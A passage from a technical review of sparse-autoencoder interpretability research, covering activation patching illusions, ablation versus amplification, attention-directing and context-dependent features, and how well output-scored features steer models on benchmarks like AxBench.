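Amplifying a feature shows that it can push the model towards some output, while ablating it at its natural strength tests whether it does so on a particular text. In the "school" example, when the input from the rest of the stream is -5, amplifying the feature can raise the logit by 10, but at its natural strength the feature contributes nothing.

In the middle layers of Gemma-2, by contrast, Liu and Deng's ablations had clear effects although output scores there are mostly near zero. A feature that can change the output may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the model.

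Even when an intervention uses a strength that occurs naturally, changing one part of an activation and leaving the rest alone can produce a combination that no real text produces.

### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a combination can mislead researchers. They study *activation patching*, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Patching along a unit direction $v$ copies only the part of the activation that lies in that direction:

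$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v$$

Here the direction $v$ both reads the difference between the prompts and writes that difference back. One part of $v$ can do the reading and another the writing, even if neither part could do both.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

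Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero without patching. Suppose we patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch reads the difference between the inputs from the first unit and writes it into the second. So although the result looks like proof that $v$ carries the input to the output, it doesn't show that $v$ does so in the unpatched network.

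Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, the model correctly predicts "Mary" as the last word. They trained a direction in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP to carry information about the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, while patching all the hidden units increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In the same test, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

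In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next step ignores, so a good description of a representation may include such directions. They also applied the test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they removed the ignored part of its direction, patching from 5 into 1 gave only 1.8, so a correct answer seemed to fail the test.

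That calculation depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. The patching formula requires length 1, and the remaining direction gives the full output of 5 when scaled back to that length. The misleading direction also gives 5, because this network's output depends on the hidden units along only one line. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden units makes the misleading direction and the faithful one swap roles.

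Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence is that patching along the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a consistent shift of nearly half matters even if it seldom changes the answer. Either view needs an explanation for why the shift was 46.7% when patching the direction but -8% when patching the whole layer.

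Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) suggest in *Whose Effect Is It?* that much of this kind of gap comes from how researchers choose the direction. In their example, a state changes by $(1, 0)$ between two prompts, and the output responds equally to both coordinates. Patching the whole change has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between the change and the output's gradient has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the second coordinate, which the prompts never changed. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, patching the whole change has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

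Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions just before the output in 14 models, using training that rewarded larger effects. These directions often had much larger effects than patching the whole state. Training them to match the effect of patching the whole state instead removed most of the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that a larger effect from a learned direction is not, by itself, stronger evidence that the model uses that direction.

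This work concerns directions that researchers trained for their effects. An ordinary SAE's decoder directions are more constrained, because they must help reconstruct activations that occur in the model. But a decoder direction can still have a component that the model seldom uses, and strong steering can make that component affect the output. Choosing the features with the strongest steering effects may favour such directions. Ablating a feature on natural text is a useful check because it tests whether the feature contributes without steering.

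### When later layers compensate

Ablation can also make a real contribution look small. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work on backup components, which are normally inactive but compensate when another component stops working. Suppose a feature adds 2 to a logit, and a backup adds 1.5 when the feature is missing. Ablating the feature then lowers the logit by only 0.5.

Kamath and colleagues saw signs of such compensation in the "Sally" example, where they had to change the attention calculation in roughly 3–10% of Haiku's heads to stop the model from repeating the name. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many had the same effect. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the change. Freezing later parts of the model can reveal a feature's original contribution, but it also removes any influence the feature normally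 has through those parts. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a feature does nothing, especially if later layers were not frozen.

### Training features for their effects

An ordinary SAE can miss a weak signal that matters to the output, and measuring effects after training may not recover it. Olmo and colleagues designed gradient SAEs to reduce this problem. They modified a type of SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest activations at each position, so that the selection also takes gradients into account. This makes a feature with a small activation but a large influence on the output more likely to stay active. With the same number of active features, these SAEs preserved the model's performance better than ordinary ones, and their features were better for steering on average. The similarly named GradSAE in *Beyond Input Activations* uses gradients only to rank the features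 of an already trained SAE.

End-to-end SAEs bring the output into the training objective itself. During training, the reconstruction replaces the original activation and the rest of the model runs as usual. The training minimises the difference between the new predictions and the original ones, along with a penalty that keeps features sparse:

$$\text{loss} = \text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid \hat{x})\big) + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

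This discourages features that help describe the activation but don't affect the prediction. It also allows the reconstruction to reach the right prediction through unusual activity in later layers, unless training also makes that activity match the original.

Methods like these could change how many input and output features researchers find, even in the same model. They also weaken the independent check that Bricken and colleagues valued in ordinary SAEs, because if training rewards a feature for affecting the output, that effect is weaker evidence that the feature is real.

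The table compares the main methods for measuring a feature's effects once it exists.

| Method | What it measures | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Tokens that a feature promotes directly | One matrix multiplication, without running the model | All indirect effects |
| Activation times gradient | Estimated contribution to a chosen output on a given text | One forward and one backward pass for all features; more with integrated gradients | Effects that do not follow a straight line |
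| Attribution graph | Steps from the input through features to the output on one prompt | Training a transcoder, at about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for Gemma-2 2B, then backward passes for each graph | Influence on attention patterns, inactive features, and anything the transcoder fails to reconstruct |
| Query Lens | Tokens that activate a feature and tokens it promotes, including indirect effects | About one pass through the relevant layers per feature and text | Differences between texts and effects of large changes |
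| Ablation | What a feature contributes at its natural strength | One run per feature and text | Contributions that later layers replace, and effects on texts where the feature is inactive |
| Amplification | What a feature can make the model do | One run per feature, prompt and strength | Whether the model normally uses the feature that way |

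## Features that fit neither type

Arad and colleagues score features on two roles, detecting tokens and promoting them. In the middle layers of Gemma-2, most features score low on both, though ablating them can still change the output. Some of these features may act on the model's attention instead of on particular tokens. Others may promote different tokens in different texts, which a fixed list of tokens can't capture.

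### Features that direct attention

Liu and Deng used the weights to look for features that influence where the next layer's attention heads look. For any two features $i$ and $j$ in the same SAE, they calculated how strongly a head would match a position where $i$ is active with a position where $j$ is active:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ multiplied by the head's query matrix, $k_j$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$ multiplied by its key matrix, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each vector. A softmax over all features $j$ turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1 for each $i$.

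A feature is a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, it gives more than 95% of its attention to ten features. It is a *key hub* if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it an average of more than 25% of their attention. The tests differ because a query has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, while any number of queries can give a large share of theirs to the same key.

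By these tests, 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists and 6% are key hubs, averaged over layers. In Llama-3.1-8B the shares are 10% and 1%. Gemma's 54% is hard to interpret because the test is lenient in some ways and strict in others. A feature needs to pass in only one of a layer's 16 heads. The calculation also scales every decoder direction to the length of a whole residual stream vector, which makes the simulated attention sharper than one feature among many could produce. But each feature has to stand out against the SAE's entire dictionary, only a small fraction of which is active on real text. Liu and Deng suggest that Llama's shares are lower partly because its SAEs have twice as many features, so several features may split one role.

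Liu and Deng also report that attention activity peaks in the middle layers. They averaged each feature's scores over all possible keys and added up the results for each head. In Gemma, the totals were negative in the early and late layers and strongly positive in between. In Llama, they were negative almost everywhere, with the largest magnitudes in the middle. This is weak evidence because a softmax ignores any constant added to all of a query's scores, so raising every score by 5 would raise the average by 5 without changing the attention. Liu and Deng mention this to explain why Llama's negative totals are harmless, but it applies equally to Gemma's peak. The counts of specialists do not have this problem, and they show specialists at every depth. In Gemma, the counts rise and fall every two layers, matching the model's alternation between layers that attend to nearby text and layers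 that attend to all of it.

The ablations are more convincing. As in their token ablations, Liu and Deng paired each feature with a comparison feature, this time one that failed both attention tests in every head. They removed each one and measured the change in attention in the specialist's strongest head. The median effect of removing a query specialist was 43 to 2,161 times that of removing its comparison feature, depending on the layer, and usually around 100 times. For key hubs, the median ratio was between 9 and 37.

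The absolute effects are more modest. Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern by a median KL divergence of 0.010 to 0.246. In a head that splits its attention equally between two positions, this would mean moving about 7 to 30 percentage points from one to the other. Removing a key hub changed the attention it received from later positions by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, but that average covers dozens of positions and could hide a large change at a few. The ratios also make the specialists look stronger than they usually are, because Liu and Deng tested each one at its peak activation and in the head where its effect should be strongest. They did not measure how much the change in attention affected the output.

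To see how this role relates to tokens, Liu and Deng added up each feature's ten highest scores in every head, once as a query and once as a key. In both Gemma models, features with coherent token lists had lower totals in most layers than features without them. The two groups overlapped heavily, and the difference was clearest among the features with the highest totals. Llama's later layers showed the same pattern.

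In Llama's first 11 layers the relationship reversed, and features that recognise particular tokens could have higher attention scores than the rest. Liu and Deng suggest that encoding new tokens for later use relies heavily on attention. An early Llama feature can therefore be a clear input feature and also strongly influence attention. Adding "attention features" as a third type would not easily fix the two-way division, because the new type would overlap with input features.

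### Features that matter only later in the text

A key hub affects positions after its own, so a test that looks only at the next token misses its effect. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain why training produces such features. When a model makes a poor prediction late in a text, the training signal flows back through attention to earlier positions. The model can therefore learn to store information there that has no immediate use, which they call *pre-caching*.

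Rofin and colleagues demonstrate this with a task in which a model first reads random tokens and then has to produce the tokens that most often followed "A". While the model is reading, knowing that the previous token was "A" does not help it predict the next token, which is random. It needs that information only later. Two-layer models learned the task with normal training, but could not learn it without the training signal from later positions.

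Rofin and colleagues also give a reason why a feature might do nothing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position can also appear at positions where it has no use. They call this *circuit sharing*. In a pretrained language model, they found that the features with an unusually large or small influence on later tokens tended to concern formal material such as code.

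### Features whose effects change with the context

A feature can also strongly influence the next token without favouring any particular token. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a feature's role can stay the same across texts. A *value-like* feature is tied to the same information wherever it is active. For example, a feature for Paris could be relevant to both a question about the capital of France and a comparison of tourist destinations. A *pointer-like* feature supports the same operation on whatever the prompt supplies. A feature involved in copying might help the model repeat "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

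To measure how consistent a feature's effects are, Hoang and colleagues developed *Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis*. They replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, once with the feature and once without it, and record how the logits differ. In context $c$, the effect of removing feature $i$ is

$$\Delta_i^{(c)} = \text{logits}\big(\hat{x}^{(c)} - a_i^{(c)} d_i\big) - \text{logits}\big(\hat{x}^{(c)}\big)$$

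Each measurement gives a list of changes, one for each token in the vocabulary. The measurement is repeated in up to 64 contexts, giving one list per context. The vector removed from the activation always points along $d_i$, so any change in the direction of the effect between contexts comes from the rest of the model.

Hoang and colleagues first test whether a feature's effects all point the same way, using the average cosine between its effects in pairs of contexts. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the logit of "France" by 2 in one context and by 1 in another, and changes nothing else. The cosine is 1, because only the size of the effect differs. If removing a copying feature lowers only the logit of "apple" in one context and only that of "car" in another, the cosine is 0. An average of at least 0.8 counts as a single direction. If the average is lower, they check for other patterns,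 such as effects that lie along one line but with opposite signs, or effects that fit within a few dimensions. Effects that spread over many dimensions count as diffuse. Some features meet none of the criteria and receive no label.

Hoang and colleagues applied this to three types of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For value-like features, they used a method that finds features whose values can be swapped to change a city's country (such as making the model place Paris in Japan) without changing its other attributes. For pointer-like features, they used four tasks that require the model to copy, look up or translate something in the prompt. They chose features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of examples, which gave 4 to 78 features per task and SAE.

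A feature can be active during a task without contributing to it, so the researchers also ablated each set of pointer-like features together. In one task, the prompt links pairs of words to labels, such as "produce" and "smell" to "find", and the model has to give the right label when a pair reappears among other words. Removing nine pointer-like features from one SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random features with similar activation left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the pointer-like features lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although in the weakest case it fell only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for random features. Because the features were removed together, some in each set may contribute nothing.

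The table shows how the effects of single features varied across contexts. It leaves out the 40–59% of value-like features that had a measurable effect in fewer than eight contexts.

| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like, all SAEs (239 features) | Value-like, ReLU SAE (7,715) | Value-like, TopK SAE (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka SAE (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
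| Low-dimensional | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| One line with both signs, or several directions | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| No label | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

Almost no feature in either group has one consistent effect on the logits. This is the clearest result, since it doesn't depend on how the remaining features are classified. Hoang and colleagues also conclude that the effects of pointer-like features are mostly diffuse, but this conclusion covers only the one-third of these features that received a label.

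The difference between the two groups is less certain. A feature passes one of the tests for low-dimensional structure if eight dimensions are enough to capture its effects. Eight effects always fit into eight dimensions, so a feature measured in only eight contexts can pass even if its effects have nothing in common. Value-like features are much more likely to have so few contexts, because pointer-like features are active in nearly every example of their task. This may explain some of the difference. Hoang and colleagues check how stable the labels are. If a label fails the check, they lower their confidence in it but still count it.

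A diffuse effect can also be regular. If a feature always raises the logit of whichever word the model should copy, its effects point in as many directions as there are words to copy. The analysis measures directions in the vocabulary, so it can't detect this regularity. The way Hoang and colleagues chose pointer-like features makes such cases likely, since a feature active in 90% of the examples has to be active for many different answers.

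Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found features whose effects are recognisable only relative to the text. They studied features of Gemma-2-2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered with pairs like this and asked a language model to judge which of the two features the new text resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when it compared the new text with earlier passages from the same text, and in 53–80% when it used passages from other texts. A description of what these features promote would have to refer to the prompt.

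Other features in the same study regulate how certain the model is. In layer 25, the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, some features write in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, and the tokens they promote are mostly meaningless. Ablating one pair lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, making the model more certain. The effect shrank when the researchers held the final normalisation fixed, which suggests that the features work by rescaling the whole residual stream, like the GPT-2 Medium neuron whose effect the logit lens doesn't show.

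### Three readings of the division

These cases leave at least three ways to understand the terms "input feature" and "output feature". They may name two kinds of feature, two ends of a gradual change across the model's layers, or particular combinations of properties that can vary separately.

If there are two kinds of features, those from a single layer should form two groups, and most should stay in their group when the text or the SAE changes. The best evidence for two kinds is the split in Arad and colleagues' scores and the different effects of amplifying the two types. But their plot combines all layers, and the available evidence from single layers does not show two groups. Liu and Deng used three measures of how coherent a prediction list is, and in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B each measure has a continuous distribution, generally with a single peak. These measures cover only the output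 side, so they don't rule out two groups on a plot of both input and output.

Roles also depend on the SAE. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features tied to a single word, which should be the easiest to classify. They ablated such features from two collections of SAEs for Gemma-3-1B and used a logit lens at the same layer to check whether the word roughly kept its rank among the model's predictions. It did for 91% of the features in one collection and 68% in the other, which suggests that other features compensated more often in the first. The gap was much smaller in Gemma-2-2B (71% and 68%). A feature's importance therefore depends partly on how the SAE divides up the activations.

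A gradual change with depth explains more of the evidence. If roles change gradually, features in neighbouring layers should have similar roles, and direct effects on the output should grow towards the last layer. Cho and colleagues found this growth even among single-word features. In Gemma-2-2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, removing one of these features lowered the logit of its word by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. The frequently active features that Sun and colleagues studied also change with depth. In the early layers they track things like the position in a sentence, and in the last layer many of them promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter.

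Cho and colleagues report the opposite trend for effects on later layers. Removing an early feature caused about seven times as much total disruption as removing a late one. However, a feature in the first quarter of a 26-layer model also has about seven times as many layers after it as a late one. If the total adds up the disruption in every later layer, the number of layers alone could explain the difference.

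Depth does not explain why features in the same layer differ. The last layer of Gemma-2-2B contains both features that promote tokens with a certain initial letter and features that adjust the model's certainty. Attention specialists in Gemma follow a two-layer pattern rather than changing gradually with depth. Wang and colleagues found that some features in a single layer are much better at driving the output than others.

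Hoang and colleagues favour a third approach, in which they assess separately what each feature detects, whether it affects the output, and how its effects vary across contexts. If these properties are separate, almost every combination of them should occur in some features. Pointer-like features are one example, because as a group they strongly affect the output but seldom in a consistent direction.

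Other features detect something clearly but have little effect on the output. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do interpretability research, and one task was to find a feature for Portuguese. The agents chose several features that were active on Portuguese text. Amplifying one made the model write fluent Portuguese, but amplifying the features that four other agents chose had no such effect on any of six prompts. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examines features that predict when a model will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Intervening on these features corrected wrong answers only 0.13 percentage points more often than intervening on random features.

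The three properties are statistically related, though. Direct effects grow with depth, and features with coherent token lists tend to have lower attention scores in Gemma. In Llama's early layers, such features tend to have higher attention scores, which is hard to explain if each feature belongs to one of two types. Current evidence best supports measuring the properties separately and treating depth as a useful but incomplete guide to them. On this view, "input feature" and "output feature" describe common combinations of the properties, and many features fit neither.

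The evidence on stability is the most limited, because Hoang and colleagues examined only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small model. This layer is near the middle of the model, where Arad and colleagues found few features with high output scores. Consistent effects should be more common near the end, where fewer layers remain to alter a feature's contribution. Removing a feature after the last layer subtracts nearly the same pattern of logits every time, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. Applying the analysis to every layer would show whether stability rises steadily with depth or varies widely among features in the same layer.

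## Whether output features are better for steering

Someone who wants to steer a model usually looks for a feature with a suitable label, which describes the text that activates the feature. Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) examined how well this works in *Evaluating feature steering*, a case study on reducing social biases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) summarise the results in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. Steering worked within a moderate range of strengths, and the model's abilities declined outside it. Steering also had unintended effects, and the texts that activated a feature did not reliably predict what it would do.

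In 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark on which SAE steering lost to much simpler methods. A model answers ordinary instructions while a researcher steers it towards some concept, such as baseball. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it stays relevant to the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

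$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. On instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, telling the model to include the concept scored about 1.07, while steering with SAE features scored 0.19 in layer 20 and 0.14 in layer 31.

Arad and colleagues' division of features may explain why SAE steering did badly on AxBench. If many of the benchmark's features detect a concept without promoting it, the average result would be poor even if some features steered well.

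### Filtering by output score

Arad and colleagues first tested this with a simpler measure than AxBench's. They steered each feature after 50 short openings, such as "She saw a", and let the model write up to 20 tokens. *Generation success* is the average number of those tokens that appear on the feature's logit-lens list. For a "hair" feature, a sentence that mentions hair twice would score 2, but a text that only repeats "hair" could score up to 20, so they discarded any steering strength that averaged more than 3. They then chose the remaining strength with the best ratio of generation success to perplexity, which measures how unnatural the text is.

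Without filtering, generation success averaged 0.5 to 0.6 in the two Gemma-2 models. Removing features with an output score below 0.01, about 60% of the total, raised the average by around 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average reached 1.1 to 1.4. Random subsets of the same sizes showed no significant improvement.

Part of this gain comes from using later layers, where features averaged about 0.8 before any filtering. Choosing a late layer therefore achieves a good share of the improvement without computing output scores. But strict filtering within those layers still raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4.

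The test also favours the output score, because both measures use the same list of 20 tokens. A feature that makes the model write fluently about a subject fails both if the subject's words are not on its list. The prompts overlap slightly too, since "In my experience," is both the prompt for the output score and one of the 50 openings. The result is still informative, because the output score is measured on one token at one high steering strength, yet it predicted what the model would write over 20 tokens at lower strengths. This shows that the score identifies features that promote their listed tokens. A test that does not use the list is needed to tell whether those features are good for steering towards a concept.

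### The improvement on AxBench

AxBench provides such a test because its judge checks for the concept without access to the token list. Arad and colleagues tested 1,000 concept-feature pairs from AxBench and reported a twofold to threefold improvement over its published SAE scores. The table compares their results with AxBench's published scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |
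| SAE, output score at least 0.01 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, no filter (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Difference in means (AxBench) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 (AxBench) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |

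Difference in means adds the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. ReFT-r1 learns from labelled examples to detect a concept and steer towards it, and LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights.

The strictest filter improves on AxBench's published SAE scores by a factor of 2.9 in layer 20 and 3.4 in layer 31. But Arad and colleagues' own runs without a filter also scored much higher than the published ones. Compared with those runs, filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and only 1.2 in layer 31. The rest of the improvement over the published scores doesn't come from selecting output features.

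Arad and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two sets of unfiltered runs comes from different instructions or from instability in the judge. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and sampled their own instructions, because AxBench had not released its sample. The order of averaging may also matter. Wang and colleagues, who follow AxBench's procedure, compute the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then average the results. Arad and colleagues describe averaging each rating over five answers and then taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the opposite, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Scored separately, both get 0, but averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, so it makes SAE steering look better beside the published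 baselines.

The filtered averages also include only the concepts whose feature passed the filter, while the baselines' averages cover the whole set. Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts passed. High output scores are uncommon in layer 20, close to the middle of the model, so the strictest filter may have left few concepts. If one in five passed and averaged 0.546, the rest must have averaged 0.23 to give the unfiltered average of 0.293. The filter would not help someone who wanted one of those other concepts. The baselines might also score higher on the concepts that pass, if those concepts are easier to steer towards.

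For both reasons, the table isn't enough to rank filtered SAEs against other methods. Arad and colleagues conclude that their features are the best representation-based method in layer 31 and reach 90.7% of the best method's performance in layer 20. The 90.7% figure matches a comparison with LoRA. Against ReFT-r1, which scored higher, it would be 87%. Prompting scored about twice as high as the filtered features in both layers. The comparison within Arad and colleagues' own runs is more reliable because the judge and the scoring stayed the same. In those runs, the output score did pick out features that steered better.

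### Interpretable features and useful features

The concept score on benchmarks like this depends on a feature's label. If the label comes from activating texts, the judge checks whether the feature makes the model write about what activates it. The feature that fires on "tourism" and promotes places such as Malibu could have a strong, predictable effect and still get a low concept score. A low score can therefore mean either that the feature is weak or that its label describes only what activates it.

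Wang and colleagues measured both interpretability (how well features' written descriptions predict when they fire) and steering in 90 SAEs, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. The steering test follows AxBench's procedure and uses each feature's description as the concept. The correlations given earlier were within single models. Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, which means that in about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the more predictable features also steered better.

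Sparsity may explain much of this weak link. Among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, the correlation was 0.54, but among those with about 520, it was -0.22. The correlation averaged 0.17 across the six sparsity levels, with a confidence interval that included zero. So among equally sparse SAEs, the more interpretable ones aren't clearly better for steering.

Choosing the most interpretable features within an SAE did not help much either. Steering with the top 10% changed the average steering score by -35% in Gemma-2-2B, +10% in Qwen-2.5-3B and -19% in Gemma-2-9B. One Gemma feature fires on the symbol for pi and has a perfect interpretability score, but its steering score is 0.

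Wang and colleagues also give the opposite case, a feature with a low interpretability score (0.57) and a high steering score (1.32). Its description is "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". Under steering, the model wrote about The Body Shop planning to open a branch. Nearly any sentence contains a word for an action or process, so the high steering score may reflect the vague description more than how well the feature steers. Vague descriptions could weaken the measured link between interpretability and steering, because they predict activations poorly but are easy for steered text to match.

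### Choosing features by the change in confidence

The selection method that Wang and colleagues propose, *Δ Token Confidence*, avoids both labels and token lists. They amplify a feature after a neutral opening and compare the probability of the most likely next token before and after:

$$\Delta C = \log p_{\text{top, before}} - \log p_{\text{top, after}}$$

The change is -1.39 if the top probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and +1.39 if it falls from 0.2 to 0.05. They look for useful features at both extremes, since both kinds have a large effect on the output. The measure can miss a feature that replaces the top token with another of equal probability, because the change is then zero.

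| Model | No selection | Output score | Δ Token Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but that figure is the difference between two percentages. Averaged over models and SAE designs, their method improved on unselected features by 127.6%, and the output score did so by 75.1%. Dividing the scores in the table gives gains over the output score of 41%, 37% and 13%. The output score did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design.

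How they chose the features may exaggerate the advantage further. For each SAE, they formed several groups of features with extreme changes in confidence, some with as few as one feature per direction, tested the groups on AxBench and kept the best. The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. They also tested groups of the same size chosen by output score, but they do not state whether they tried several of these and kept the best. A fair test would choose the group using some concepts or instructions and report its score on others.

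After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. This is the study's clearest evidence that the best features for steering can't be identified by how well their inputs are explained, but it does not show that those features are bad detectors.

### Good steering features found from their inputs

A May 2026 paper complicates the case for output scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found features that steer well mainly by checking what activates them. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fires and predicted the tag whenever that share exceeded a threshold. They then looked for features whose predictions closely matched a tag, with a heavy penalty for firing on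 posts without it. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches.

With these features and labels, SAE steering of instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B came close to LoRA's published AxBench score on several forums. Prompting, the simplest baseline, still did better, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on layer 32 but not layer 17, so the layer 17 results are a fairer test of whether it generalises. They could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same approach.

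Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen also compared their features with randomly chosen ones, using the existing Neuronpedia labels for both. Their features steered better, even when selected without the output score. Arad and colleagues had concluded that what activates a feature is a poor predictor of how well it steers. That seems too strong, at least for features that track a topic.

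The two results are easier to reconcile given that the methods select different kinds of features. Even the lowest threshold that Jørgensen and Hansen tried required a feature to fire on 5% of a post's tokens. A feature that stays active throughout a discussion of baseball would meet that threshold, but one that fires only on the word "baseball" seldom would. Arad and colleagues' input score is higher for features that fire on one word and its variants, like the "primary" feature. Topic features may steer better because the model can use the topic in many possible next sentences, although neither study tests this explanation.

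The simpler labels also account for some of the improvement. A tag such as "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many automated descriptions, and prompting also scored higher with the tags. But for the concept rating alone, the gap between prompting and SAE steering nearly closed, so the labels can't account for all of the improvement. The comparison with LoRA is less reliable because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, not the tags.

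The examples show why prompting still works better than feature steering. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a "China" feature and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model described sights in Beijing. The answer got the top rating for the concept but zero for relevance, so its overall score was zero. Steering with an "alcohol" feature worked better. The model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added advice to drink responsibly. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for checking what a feature represents than for products.

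### Effects that change with strength

Testing a feature at only one strength can also give the wrong idea of what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore test features over a *steering grid*, in which they vary the strength and compare steering one feature, steering several together, and adding a random direction.

One of their features in Qwen3-1.7B is labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fires on passages where a model explains that it is only an AI. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature at the highest strength reduced that share to zero, when it should have raised it. At half that strength, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Suppressing a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result, with the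 model replacing the disclaimer with a collective "we".

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes an *activation regime*, the conditions under which the feature is normally active, rather than the effect of moving along its direction. This goes further than the finding that a feature's effects can differ between texts, because here the effect changed with steering strength on the same questions. Such switches may be rare. A search through the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent example, and the researchers note that Qwen's text was already becoming incoherent at the strengths where its style changed.

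Common automatic checks, which look for repeated phrases and very short answers, missed the breakdown in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. Steering studies that rely on these checks may therefore overestimate how far they can push a feature before the text deteriorates.

Testing features one at a time can miss their combined effect. The researchers suppressed three Qwen features, connected with philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder, while the model wrote recipes or explained how to change a tyre. The text stayed intact when they suppressed one feature at a time, but when they suppressed all three at the same setting, the model wrote placeholders where the ingredients or tools should have been.

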